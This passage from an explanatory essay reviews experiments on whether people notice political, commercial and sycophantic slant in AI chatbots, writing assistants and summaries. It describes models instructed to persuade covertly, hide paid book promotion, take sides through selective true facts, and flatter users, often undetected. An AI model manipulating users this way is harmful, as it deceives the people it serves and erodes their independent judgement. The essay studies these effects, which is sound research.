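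The paper does not state how many people called the neutral chatbot biased, but the number can be calculated from its other counts. Across all three groups, 195 people judged correctly whether their chatbot was biased. Of these, 101 had used a slanted chatbot, so 94 had used the neutral one. The other 17 of the 111 people with the neutral chatbot called it biased, a false-alarm rate of 15%. Together with the detection rate for the slanted chatbots, this gives a d′ of about 1.1 and a threshold (c) of about 0.47. As a group, users could tell the slanted chatbots from the neutral one moderately well, and were somewhat reluctant to say "biased".

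An earlier version of the paper gave the share who recognised the bias as about two-thirds. That figure may have been the 65% of all 299 participants who answered correctly, including those who rightly saw no bias in the neutral chatbot. If so, it overstated how many users of a slanted chatbot noticed the bias.

The 15% also deserves some caution. The neutral chatbot moved people in a liberal direction on two of the policies, so a user who called it biased was not obviously mistaken. Fisher and colleagues suggest a more innocent explanation for the shift, which is that conservatives may simply like the Lacey Act once they learn that it carries criminal penalties. It is hard to say what a neutral chatbot would look like. The question was also broad. It asked whether the chatbot was "biased in any way", not which way it leaned, so a yes might have come from someone who had a different bias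 in mind or who believes that all AI is biased.

### Why the shares differ so much

| Experiment | Where the slant appeared | What people were asked | Share who reported a slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues, users who shared the slant | Suggestions while writing | Were they "reasonable and balanced"? | 10% |
| Jakesch and colleagues, users who opposed it | Suggestions while writing | The same | 30% |
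| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Suggestions while writing | The same | About 25% at most |
| Fisher and colleagues | Answers and advice in a chat | Were the models "biased in any way"? | 54% |

How the question was asked could account for a large part of the gap. In the writing experiments, people had to disagree with a favorable statement to report a slant. The question in the chatbot experiment used the word "biased" and offered no middle answer. Both features lower the threshold for reporting a slant, and the earlier formulas show how much difference a threshold can make. If people can tell slanted from neutral text as well as the chatbot users did, with a d′ of 1.1, but are more reluctant to complain, they might report 20% of slanted assistants and 2% or 3% of neutral ones. That 20% lies between the 10% and the 30% of the 2023 experiment. So the two groups of users may have been equally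 perceptive, but we can't check without a neutral writing assistant for comparison.

There are also good reasons to think slant is easier to notice in a chat. A chatbot's user has asked for information or advice and only has to read the reply, while a writer is focused on their own argument and sees each suggestion mainly as a way to finish the sentence. After accepting a few words, the writer can't easily tell whose argument it is. Chat also lets the user push back. Someone who objects that schools are underfunded and gets another paragraph about veterans has evidence of the chatbot's slant that another writing suggestion would not have given them.

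The amount of slanted text matters too. Fisher and colleagues' participants had three conversations with the same slanted chatbot before anyone asked them about bias. Participants in the 2023 experiment wrote for a few minutes. They often started their own sentences, and over a third of the model's endings for those sentences did not take the intended side. The strength of the slant is harder to compare directly because the researchers checked it in different ways. Jakesch and colleagues had people rate the suggestions, while Fisher and colleagues gave their chatbots a political questionnaire. The neutral chatbot declined to take a position on 76% of the questions, the conservative one on 6% and the liberal one on none.

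The participants also differed, as the chatbot experiment recruited only declared Democrats and Republicans, who may recognise a party line more quickly than most internet users. None of the experiments varied one of these differences while holding the others fixed, so nobody can say how much each contributes. The wording of the question would be the easiest to test, by giving users of the same assistant one of two versions, half getting each.

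### Whether noticing protects

Fisher and colleagues tested whether people who recognised an adviser's bias discounted its advice. They added a term for recognition to their statistical model, and it made no significant difference in either task. They concluded that people who recognised the bias were influenced much like those who did not.

That conclusion goes further than the test supports. Participants decided for themselves whether the chatbot was biased after it had already influenced them, so those it persuaded may have been less inclined to call it biased. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they may have had too few participants to find an effect.

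The way they scored opinions could also hide a protective effect of noticing the slant. They counted a move towards the conservative position as positive and a move towards the liberal one as negative, and their tables show a single term for noticing across all the chatbots. Suppose that noticing a slant halves its effect. People who noticed would then score lower than people who did not with the conservative chatbot, and higher with the liberal one. A single term averages these two differences, so they could largely cancel out even if noticing had protected everyone who did it. A model would need to let the effect of noticing differ between the chatbots to detect this protection.

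The cancelling should matter less for the policies that liberals favour, since only the conservative chatbot moved people there. Among Democrats, the term for noticing was −0.31, compared with 1.52 for the conservative chatbot itself. Among Republicans, it was −0.02. Noticing may have protected Democrats a little, but neither term is distinguishable from zero. The same objection applies to another of the paper's findings, that people who say they know more about AI were influenced less, because it also rests on a single term.

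Better evidence comes from the second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, in which the researchers decided who would know about the slant. They told some participants that the assistant was biased before the writing task, and others right afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift in attitudes. Sterling Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this surprised the team, because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation.

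How much this result shows depends on whether the warning helped people notice the bias. Someone can accept that an assistant is biased and still find each suggestion fair when it appears. Williams-Ceci suggested that a warning might have to appear next to the slanted text to have any effect. She also said the warnings did not "reliably" reduce the influence, so they may have had a small benefit that the experiment could not detect. Still, participants had been told outright about a bias that most users fail to notice, and on average this did not reverse the shift in their opinions.

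A possible reason is that the influence does not depend on the user's opinion of the assistant. Psychologists have long known that getting people to write something can change what they believe. According to Dolan, Williams-Ceci considers three explanations possible. People may adjust their attitude to fit what they have written, to avoid feeling inconsistent. They may infer what they think from their own essay. Or the suggestions may make one side's arguments easier to recall when they answer the survey.

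If either of the first two accounts is right, a debriefing about the assistant's bias comes too late, because the essay is already written and has the writer's name on it. Both accounts fit the finding that suggestions worked better than a list of the same arguments. They fit less well with the shift among people who accepted no suggestions, since those people wrote every word themselves. The third account explains that shift more easily, because a person can reject a sentence and still remember the argument in it.

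Jakesch and colleagues found another sign that the suggestions did not sway people through argument alone. The shift towards the assistant's side was there from the first sentence of the posts and stayed about the same size. If the suggestions had gradually convinced people, it should have grown. The first sentence shows only which words people accepted, not what they believed, but accepting the words may be how the change of opinion begins.

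People's opinions can also shift when they aren't writing anything. In *The Answer Bot Effect* (2022), Robert Epstein and colleagues had Americans ask a simulated voice assistant about two candidates for prime minister of Australia, or read an answer box above search results. Slanted answers shifted which candidate people preferred. When the researchers disguised the slant, almost no one noticed it, but the shifts remained large. Participants knew only what the researchers had told them about the candidates, so the size of the shifts is weak evidence of what would happen in an election where voters already have a favourite.

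In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot showed people groups of 12 faces and asked whether each group looked more happy or more sad. After answering, participants saw a biased algorithm's answer and were asked whether they wanted to change their own. They switched in about 33% of cases when the algorithm disagreed with them and in 0.3% when it agreed. As they repeated the task, their own judgements also became more biased. Participants switched deliberately each time, but they were often unaware of how much the algorithm had influenced them overall.

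## Slant made of true statements: selection, framing, sources and promotion

Fact-checkers test one statement at a time, so they can approve every sentence of a text that still favours one side. The slant may lie in which facts the text includes, which it leaves out, what it puts first, or how warmly it describes things. The chatbot that turned a Republican against multifamily zoning used arguments that real opponents make. Researchers had told that model to take a side, but the same kind of slant can appear when someone asks for a summary, a history lesson or a book recommendation.

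### Two summaries of the same facts

Suppose that Tarnford, an invented town, makes its buses free for a year. A reporter's notes contain these facts:

- People made 2.6 million bus trips, up from 2 million the year before.
- Car traffic in the centre fell by 2%. In earlier years it had risen or fallen by up to 3%.
- The trial cost £1.8 million, and the budget was £1.5 million.
- The share of buses running late rose from 12% to 19%.
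- In a survey of passengers, 71% wanted to keep free travel. In a survey of all residents, 48% wanted to keep it and 41% wanted to end it.
- The council votes on the scheme in May.

A fairly neutral summary might read:

> Bus trips in Tarnford rose by 30%, from 2 million to 2.6 million, in a year of free travel. Car traffic in the centre fell by 2%, a change no larger than in earlier years. The trial cost £1.8 million, £300,000 over budget, and the share of late buses rose from 12% to 19%. Among residents, 48% want to keep free travel and 41% want to end it. The council votes in May.

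A slanted one might read:

> People in Tarnford made 600,000 more bus trips in a year of free travel, and car traffic in the centre fell. Passengers value the scheme, and 71% want to keep it. Some buses ran late. In May the council will decide the future of this £1.8 million investment in public transport.

| Subject | Neutral summary | Slanted summary | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus trips | Up 30%, from 2 to 2.6 million | 600,000 more | The starting figure is gone, so the reader can't judge the size of the rise |
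| Car traffic | Down 2%, no more than usual | "Fell" | The reader can't tell that the fall may mean nothing |
| Cost | £1.8 million, £300,000 over budget | "£1.8 million investment" | The overspend is gone, and a warmer word describes the cost |
| Late buses | From 12% to 19% | "Some buses ran late" | The sentence would have been just as true before the trial |
| Opinion | Residents: 48% for, 41% against | Passengers: 71% for | The figure comes from the more favourable survey |
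| Vote | In May | In May | Nothing |

A fact-checker who compares the slanted summary with the notes will find support for every claim in it. If the score is the percentage of a summary's claims that the notes support, both summaries get 100%. Leaving out the overspend doesn't lower the slanted summary's score, because the score counts only the claims a summary makes.

The checker could instead start from the notes and look for what is missing from the summary. That would reveal the overspend and the residents' survey. But the neutral summary leaves out the survey of passengers, and a supporter of free buses could fairly object that passengers know the scheme best. Every summary has to omit things, and people will disagree about which omissions matter.

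Each of the five changes in the table also has an innocent explanation, since the slanted version is shorter and easier to read, but it is suspicious that all five favour the scheme. If a careless writer's five choices were each equally likely to help or hurt the scheme, all five would help it or all five would hurt it about one time in sixteen. An editor with the notes would have good reason to suspect a slant but could not be sure of it from one text. An ordinary reader, without the notes, has only the word "investment" as a clue.

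### Accounts of history

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues tested whether accurate accounts with different framing lead readers to different opinions. They recruited 1,912 people, roughly representative of the US population, to read about two events. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was a 1968 campaign by student groups for university courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour.

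Some participants read summaries from Wikipedia. The others read default, liberal or conservative summaries by GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. For the default summaries, the researchers told the model only to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative ones, they first used survey data to give the model a set of political opinions. After each summary, participants answered questions on related current issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to promote social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

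| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.10 more liberal | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.21 more liberal | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | 0.11 more conservative | 0.13 |

These effects are small. If opinions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the default version would be more liberal than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. For the liberal version, it would be about 58%. According to AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, a press release on the study, the effects could compound in someone who often asks chatbots for facts. That is plausible, but participants gave their opinions right after reading, so the experiment can't show whether the shifts last or add up.

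The default version is the most interesting because nobody had asked for a slant, but its result is the least certain. Shu and colleagues found no reliable difference between the default version and Wikipedia among liberal, moderate or conservative readers, and a further analysis moderately supported there being no difference. This can't be exactly right if the overall effect is 0.10, since an effect that is zero in every group is also zero overall. Most likely there is a small effect that is hard to detect in a third of the sample, though chance may account for some of the overall difference. The evidence for the liberal version is stronger, because it moved all three groups by about the same amount. The conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives.

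The comparison also uses Wikipedia as its baseline. GPT-4o's accounts left readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia's did, which could mean that GPT-4o leans left, that Wikipedia leans right on these two events, or both. However, the researchers found that GPT-4o tended to give a liberal framing to many similar events, even without the instruction to act as a historian.

The article does not report asking readers whether they noticed a slant, so it is evidence only of influence. A slant would have been hard to notice anyway, because each participant read only one version of each event. Someone who has never seen another account of the Seattle strike can't easily tell what a different writer would have emphasised.

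### Summaries that change the tone

Researchers can at least compare a summary with the original text. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had several language models summarise Amazon reviews of electronics and transcripts of broadcast interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the two labels differed in 26.42% of cases.

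*How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, UC San Diego's account of the research, presents almost the same figure as the percentage of reviews whose sentiment changed, but that average also includes interviews. Averaging the rates for each model gives about 22% for reviews and 30% for interviews.

A summary can change the label by changing the emphasis. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of a long review of a Samsung tablet. The reviewer liked the tablet's apps, speed and look and enjoyed it "most of the time", but complained about storage, connection problems and the battery, and was returning it. GPT-3.5's summary mentioned the apps and the customisation, then listed the complaints and the return, and the label went from neutral to negative. Everything in the summary was in the review,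 and since the reviewer was returning the tablet, the summary arguably captured the verdict better than the "neutral" label did.

Some of the measured changes may also be labelling errors. When the researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, the model that labelled the sentiment, on 500 reviews, its labels matched the customer's star rating 92% of the time. If its errors on a review and on the summary were independent, they alone would make the two labels differ in about 15% of pairs. Three of the six models appeared to change the sentiment at about that rate, in 14.5% to 16% of cases. The errors are probably not independent, because a review that is hard to label is likely to have a summary that is also hard to label. Still, the true rate of change could be well below the reported one.

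The models may also give too much weight to whatever comes first. Alessa and colleagues split each original into thirds and measured how closely the summary resembled each part. In about 10% of cases, the summary was clearly closer to the beginning than to the middle. If a review opens with praise and complains later, such a summary will make the product sound better than the reviewer found it. But good human summaries may also draw heavily on the opening, and a peer reviewer objected that the researchers had not compared the models with human summarisers. They agreed that their study couldn't show whether people do better, but said the relevant question was whether the models' biases are acceptable in an automated system.

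To test whether a change of tone affects decisions, the researchers asked 70 people whether they would buy products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. They said they would buy in 84% of cases after reading an AI summary and in 52% after reading the original review. The summaries also raised the price participants would pay by 4.5%.

This is a large effect, but the researchers had picked extreme examples. They used only summaries that turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. For the four models whose changes they broke down by direction, that happened in about 4% of review summaries. It was more common for a positive review to become neutral, in 6% to 7% of cases for three of the models and 21% for the fourth. If the effect on buyers were the same across all of that 4%, it would add about one purchase per hundred summaries, and the more frequent shifts away from praise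 could easily cancel it out. So it would be a mistake to conclude that AI summaries in general make people buy more. (The published figure of "32% more likely" is also a difference of 32 percentage points. In relative terms, people were about 60% more likely to buy.)

The models were mostly small. Three had about 4 billion parameters or fewer, a fourth had 8 billion, and the only commercial one was GPT-3.5. Larger current models may preserve a review's tone better, but Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, changed the sentiment of 26.5% of reviews, more than GPT-3.5 or either Llama model.

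Like the history experiment, this one measured influence. It recorded what people would buy and how much they would pay, not whether anyone suspected that the summary was more positive than the review. Shoppers could find out by opening the review, but summaries are meant to save them from doing that.

### Where the facts come from

An assistant that searches the web also chooses its sources, and a slanted source can supply accurate facts. Some political groups run websites that look like local newspapers. A reader who sees such a site cited under an answer about an election will probably mistake it for a real one.

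Suppose an answer about a candidate's voting record cites a site of this kind. The votes it lists may all be real, but the site may have reported only the ones that its backers dislike. Unless the answer mentions who runs the site, a reader has to know it already or look it up. (Labels on sources are one proposed remedy.)

Assistants often seem to rely on sources with a stake in the subject. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that researchers asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and 35% of the answers on foreign policy cited state-controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT or China's Global Times. It is less clear that chatbots are worse than ordinary search. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test carried out with NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability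 ratings for news sites. AI answers and ordinary search results pointed to state-controlled and state-aligned sites at largely similar rates.

Checking sources one at a time can miss a slant, just as checking sentences one at a time can. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study of the sources that chatbots cite when they check political claims. NewsGuard rated nearly 99% of the sources "generally credible", but taken together they leaned left. Whether that lean is a fault depends, again, on the baseline.

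### Paid promotion inside answers

Advertising is a useful test of whether people notice slant, because the researchers know which product the model is supposed to favour. It is also a practical concern, because advertising is the obvious way to fund commercial chat-based search. Zelch, Hagen and Potthast (2024) start from that funding question in *A User Study on the Acceptance of Native Advertising in Generative IR*. Advertisements have their own place on a search page, whereas the same sentences in a chatbot's answer can both advise the user and promote a product.

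In the pilot study *Commercialized Generative AI* (2023), researchers had GPT-4 and another chatbot work advertisements into their answers and asked annotators to judge the results. The annotators found brand names within a recipe quite subtle. The last line often gave the advertisement away, such as one that praised a cake "infused with the unique taste of Nescafé".

Unlike the annotators, who knew they were judging advertisements, the 179 participants in *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) were told that the study was about a chatbot's personality. They used the chatbot for about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals and drafting a cover letter. For one group, it worked a product or brand into every answer where it was even slightly relevant. A second group got the same advertisements with a "Sponsored" link in the corner of the answer. A control group saw no advertisements.

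Depending on the version, between 67% and 88% of the people who got advertisements noticed products or brands in the answers. Fewer realised that these were advertisements, though the researchers give no exact share. One participant saw that a story mentioned Marvel but thought the mention was simply relevant. Another noticed Coursera and LinkedIn but assumed that the chatbot named them because they were popular. Some people mistook the advertising links for references, which made the answers seem better sourced. With GPT-4o, users rated the chatbot with unlabelled advertisements as more credible than the one with none.

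The label did not help much. About half of the people shown it said they had not noticed it, and only four clicked on it. Roughly 18 people asked the chatbot about the advertisements, including one who asked whether it was a "spokesbot" for a fish company it had mentioned three times. The chatbot averaged almost eight advertisements per conversation, which probably made them easier to spot than real ones would be. Nearly all the participants had used other chatbots, and some recognised the advertising because ChatGPT did not behave that way.

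In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured both whether people noticed promotion and whether it influenced them, using more recent models and a real choice. They asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to pick a Kindle book to keep from a catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better than the rest, and someone who ignored the promotion would pick one about 20% of the time.

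One group used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top. The others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For some, the chatbot showed the sponsored books first but used their original descriptions. For others, the researchers told the model to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. In the open version of this condition, people saw a warning at the start and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. In the covert version, the researchers told the model to hide the persuasion.

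Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or steering and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Participants who reported no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted the books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
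| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral wording | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting a book first had much less effect than how the chatbot talked about it. The first two rows of the table don't differ reliably, while persuasion more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The five models were about equally effective.

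The detection score combines whether people noticed any steering with whether they could name the sponsored books. Most people did not notice any steering. Only 22.3% of those who used the persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but 80.1% of the books this group named were sponsored. Among those who used the chatbot that hid its persuasion, 14.6% reported bias.

About 10% of users reported bias even when the chatbot used neutral wording and only placed sponsored books first, an estimate that comes from dividing the detection score by the accuracy of those who reported bias. If these reports count as false alarms, sensitivity (d′) for the persuasive chatbot is about 0.5, roughly half that of Fisher and colleagues' participants with partisan chatbots. The true figure may be a little higher, since the neutrally worded chatbot did favour sponsored books and reports of bias in it had some basis.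 Shoppers may also have less reason than voters to be wary. People know that politics has two sides and roughly what each sounds like, but few could say what a chatbot would recommend if nobody were paying for it.

Unlike the experiments with slanted writing assistants, these results are good evidence that the same people were influenced and failed to notice. Persuasive wording raised the share who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points over placement alone, yet only 22% of participants reported any bias. Even if the chatbot swayed all of that 22%, about 12% of all participants must have chosen a sponsored book because of the persuasion and reported no bias. The real share is probably larger, because some of those who noticed the bias will have resisted the persuasion.

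Hiding the chatbot's persuasion made it harder to detect, but the chatbot also persuaded fewer people, presumably because it had to avoid the more forceful kinds of recommendation. The covert chatbot still sold more than the search page did.

The score of 35.1% with labels probably understates how many people noticed the warning and the label on every promoted book. The survey asked about bias, and someone who had read the labels might reasonably answer that there was none, since the system had disclosed which books it was promoting. Salvi and colleagues suggest something similar. The label's effect on choices doesn't depend on how people understood the question, and it was also small. The share who picked a sponsored book fell by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

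Participants could also take a dollar instead of the book, and most took the dollar. The researchers offered the choice again after revealing which books were sponsored. In each of the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book then fell by about 5 percentage points. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along, so being told afterwards evidently affected some of them in a way the labels had not.

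## Which slant people see: the reader's own views and trust in machines

In a study by Jakesch and colleagues, 30% of users who disagreed with the slant of a writing assistant said its suggestions were not balanced, compared with 10% of those who agreed. Research on news audiences found much the same pattern decades earlier.

### The hostile media effect

In September 1982 a Lebanese militia allied with Israel killed many civilians in Beirut. For *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed students six American television news reports on the massacre. Students who supported Israel thought the reports were biased against Israel, while those who supported the Arab side thought the same reports favoured it. Each group also noticed more unfavourable remarks about its own side than the other group did, and expected the coverage to turn neutral viewers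 against that side.

People with strong views tend to see even-handed coverage as favouring their opponents, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. Other researchers have since found it with news about abortion, global warming and election campaigns, and a meta-analysis by Hansen and Kim (2011) put its usual size at small to moderate.

There are two main explanations. Partisans may take in different content, because remarks against their own side stand out. Or they may agree about the content but judge it by different standards. For example, someone sure that one side is almost wholly to blame will think a report that divides blame equally is unfair.

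To illustrate the second explanation, suppose texts range from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right), and a conservative reader feels that +1 is fair. A text at +1 then seems neutral to her, a text at 0 seems to lean left, and a text at −1 seems to lean twice as far left as it does. The same shift in what feels fair would make readers miss aligned slant (slant that favours what they already believe) and call some neutral text biased. They should still be able to tell which of two texts leans further left.

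Researchers also describe a *relative* hostile media effect, which applies when the text really is slanted. Jia and Liu (2021), in *Algorithmic or Human Source?*, write that partisans judge the bias of slanted news differently depending on whether it favours their side. Both sides may therefore agree on which way a text leans but disagree about how far.

### How Democrats and Republicans rate AI answers

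The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall ran the largest test of this kind on AI text. They put 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship, to 24 language models from eight companies (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). Then 10,007 Americans compared answers in pairs and judged their slant, giving 180,126 ratings, or about 18 per person. The raters did not know which model had written which answer (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

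Both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. For example, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the death penalty should be abolished because it gives people no second chance, and did not mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter crime. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, and saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in those of seven.

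(Harrison also reports that, on average, raters' scores for Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. That is hard to square with both parties seeing a slant in at least one of the two, unless the parties saw it leaning in opposite directions or the two counts used different standards.)

The hostile media effect alone can't produce this result, because it should have led Democrats to see neutral answers as leaning right. The answers must have leaned further left than what feels fair to a typical Democrat. The difference between the parties fits the relative effect, since they mostly agreed on the direction of the slant but disagreed about its size.

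Westwood, Grimmer and Hall repeated the survey with models released by late summer 2025, and Hall described the results in *AI’s Political Architecture*. Republicans again saw more left-wing slant than Democrats in every model, but this time Democrats saw it in only three of the five major ones. Democrats missed slant toward their own side in at least one of the other two, but not necessarily both, because the five included Google's Gemini, which raters as a whole did not score as noticeably left-leaning.

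Raters' expectations of AI seem to explain little of the slant they reported. Expectations about particular companies can't explain much, because the answers carried no names. Raters also scored Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the most left-leaning model in the second survey, which few people would have guessed from Musk's reputation. A general belief that AI leans left is harder to rule out, since it could have shifted every score to the left. But it should have shifted Google's scores too, and those were near neutral. Unless Google's models really lean right, this suggests that the effect was small.

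I therefore take the ratings as good evidence of something in the text. Whether it is a real slant depends on the baseline, which here is roughly what Americans in 2025 found fair. That baseline is reasonable for the death penalty, where people can agree on the facts and still disagree about which values matter most, but it would be a poor one for a question with a factual answer. Hall told Harrison that users may see a correct answer as slanted, and that he and his colleagues planned to test questions where the facts are clear.

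The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance. Raters then saw less slant and thought the answers were better, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans, according to Polarization Research Lab. A Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty included strong arguments for both sides and a note that states remain divided.

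The neutral answers also used words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful" more often. The improvement is therefore hard to interpret, because readers might have responded to the extra arguments, the cautious vocabulary or both. The slanted summary of Tarnford's free buses would probably seem fairer if it began by calling public transport a complex issue, even though it would still leave out the overspend. Researchers could separate the two effects by adding the vocabulary to some answers and the missing arguments to others.

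The survey also made slant easier to see than it usually is. The researchers asked raters to look for it and had them compare two answers to the same question, so an argument missing from one could appear in the other. A person who asks ChatGPT about the death penalty gets only one answer, isn't asked to look for slant, and may well notice less.

### Chatbots that agree with the user

A more direct test of aligned slant is to have people talk to a chatbot that takes their side. Developers call a chatbot sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters users too much. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared sycophantic chatbots with disagreeable ones in three experiments with 3,285 people in total.

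*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment, which had 1,083 American participants. Some discussed gun control with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had told to affirm participants' views. Others got a version that questioned those views and offered other perspectives, or one with no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and changed the topics to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

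People saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. The researchers had given instructions to both, so this is a fairly clear example of the first prediction. Users had some reason to call the disagreeing chatbot biased, because it had been instructed to challenge them, but they missed that the agreeing one had been given instructions too. It is less clear that the second prediction came true. If the disagreeing chatbot mostly added arguments that a user had left out, the conversation as a whole may have been more balanced than the user thought, but an instruction to challenge someone is hardly neutral.

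Conversations with the sycophantic chatbots also left people with more extreme opinions and more certainty about them, while the disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. In the third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, Rathje and colleagues separated the facts a chatbot gave from the validation it offered. The one-sided facts were mainly responsible for the change in opinions, and the validation for how much people enjoyed the conversation. Being on guard against flattery would therefore not protect users from the main cause of the change in their opinions.

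People make the same mistake about advice on their own lives. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a real quarrel from their past. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than those whose chatbot did not, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Participants in the research often called a chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it merely echoed them.

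One observation from the same research goes against the second prediction. Partisans see neutral news coverage as hostile, but when Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies to people asking about a quarrel, people often seemed to take them as implicit support. Perhaps people who ask whether they behaved badly half expect to hear yes, so anything milder is good news. The hostile media effect may therefore not apply to every subject on which people ask chatbots for advice.

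People also notice flattery. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots on uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. On average, they rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations above less sycophantic ones. If the ratings follow bell curves, a random rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would be higher than a random rating of a less sycophantic one about 95% of the time. The gap was much smaller for excitement (0.46 standard deviations) than for uncritical agreement (2.17).

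These results can all be true, because agreeing too readily and being biased are different complaints. A supporter of gun control may notice that a chatbot agreed with everything she typed and think it did so because she was right. If so, asking users whether a chatbot is "biased" will miss much of what they noticed, and asking whether it agrees too much will overstate how many consider the agreement a fault.

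Hall draws a more hopeful conclusion from the ratings of default answers. In the late-summer survey, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave the highest marks for quality to answers scored as unslanted, which he takes as a sign that people do not want political echo chambers. Rathje and colleagues, however, found that people preferred the chatbots that agreed with them. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because a person can sincerely want an unbiased answer and pick the agreeing chatbot if it seems unbiased. Hall's raters also judged answers to standard questions, none of which had been adapted to the rater. Even so, each party thought better of answers slanted its own way than the other party did.

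### The belief that machines are objective

Readers' beliefs about the author also matter. Gunther and Liebhart (2006) gave partisans an article about genetically modified food. Readers showed a strong hostile media effect when told that a journalist had written it, but no effect when told that a student had written the same article.

A machine might have a similar advantage. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed that people assume a machine has no opinions and so must be objective, a mental shortcut called the machine heuristic. Researchers test this by keeping the text the same and changing the author's name, so any difference in perceived bias must come from the reader's beliefs about the author.

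Cloudy, Banks and Bowman (2021) showed people a Facebook preview of a news story about a report on abortion, with a neutral headline. Naming an AI as the author made people think of machines as more objective, which made the story seem less hostile. The effect was indirect, though, and a headline without arguments gives partisans little to object to.

In two experiments in late 2022, 1,197 Americans read a whole article on gun regulation, with equal numbers of arguments for and against, under the name of a journalist, an AI or both. Participants found the article less hostile when they thought an AI had written it. Only people with negative or moderate attitudes towards AI showed this effect. The researchers had expected the opposite, since people who like AI should be the most inclined to think it objective.

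That result makes me doubt that the machine heuristic is the whole explanation. The student's article suggests that readers may also be suspicious mainly of journalists, and lose that suspicion when anyone else is the author. Someone who distrusts the press could then find a machine's article fairer without having a high opinion of machines.

Readers can also see an author as unbiased without trusting it, because an impartial author can still be incompetent. In *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?*, readers trusted human journalists more than AI journalists but saw the AI journalists as less biased.

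All these experiments took place before most people had used ChatGPT or heard politicians argue about it. President Trump has since campaigned against what he calls "woke AI", and Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's raters saw a left-wing slant in most models. Republicans in particular probably no longer take an AI byline as a sign of fairness.

The best newer evidence concerns trust in personal advice. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 801 people imagine themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs and told others that an AI had. People who thought a person had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher and the writer's integrity 1.09 points higher on a seven-point scale. The AI label was a disadvantage this time, but that does not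 contradict the older results outright, because integrity differs from impartiality and personal advice differs from news. People may think a machine is less biased about gun control and still prefer a human's advice about a family quarrel.

Lower trust did not detectably protect people from flattering replies. Replies that took the reader's side made people feel more in the right, by about 1.55 points, and the stated author made no significant difference to this effect. But people who saw the adviser as more objective were influenced more by flattering replies. The researchers did not assign that belief at random, so people who hold it may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that the machine heuristic still affects readers who use it.

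### Answers that move towards the user's side

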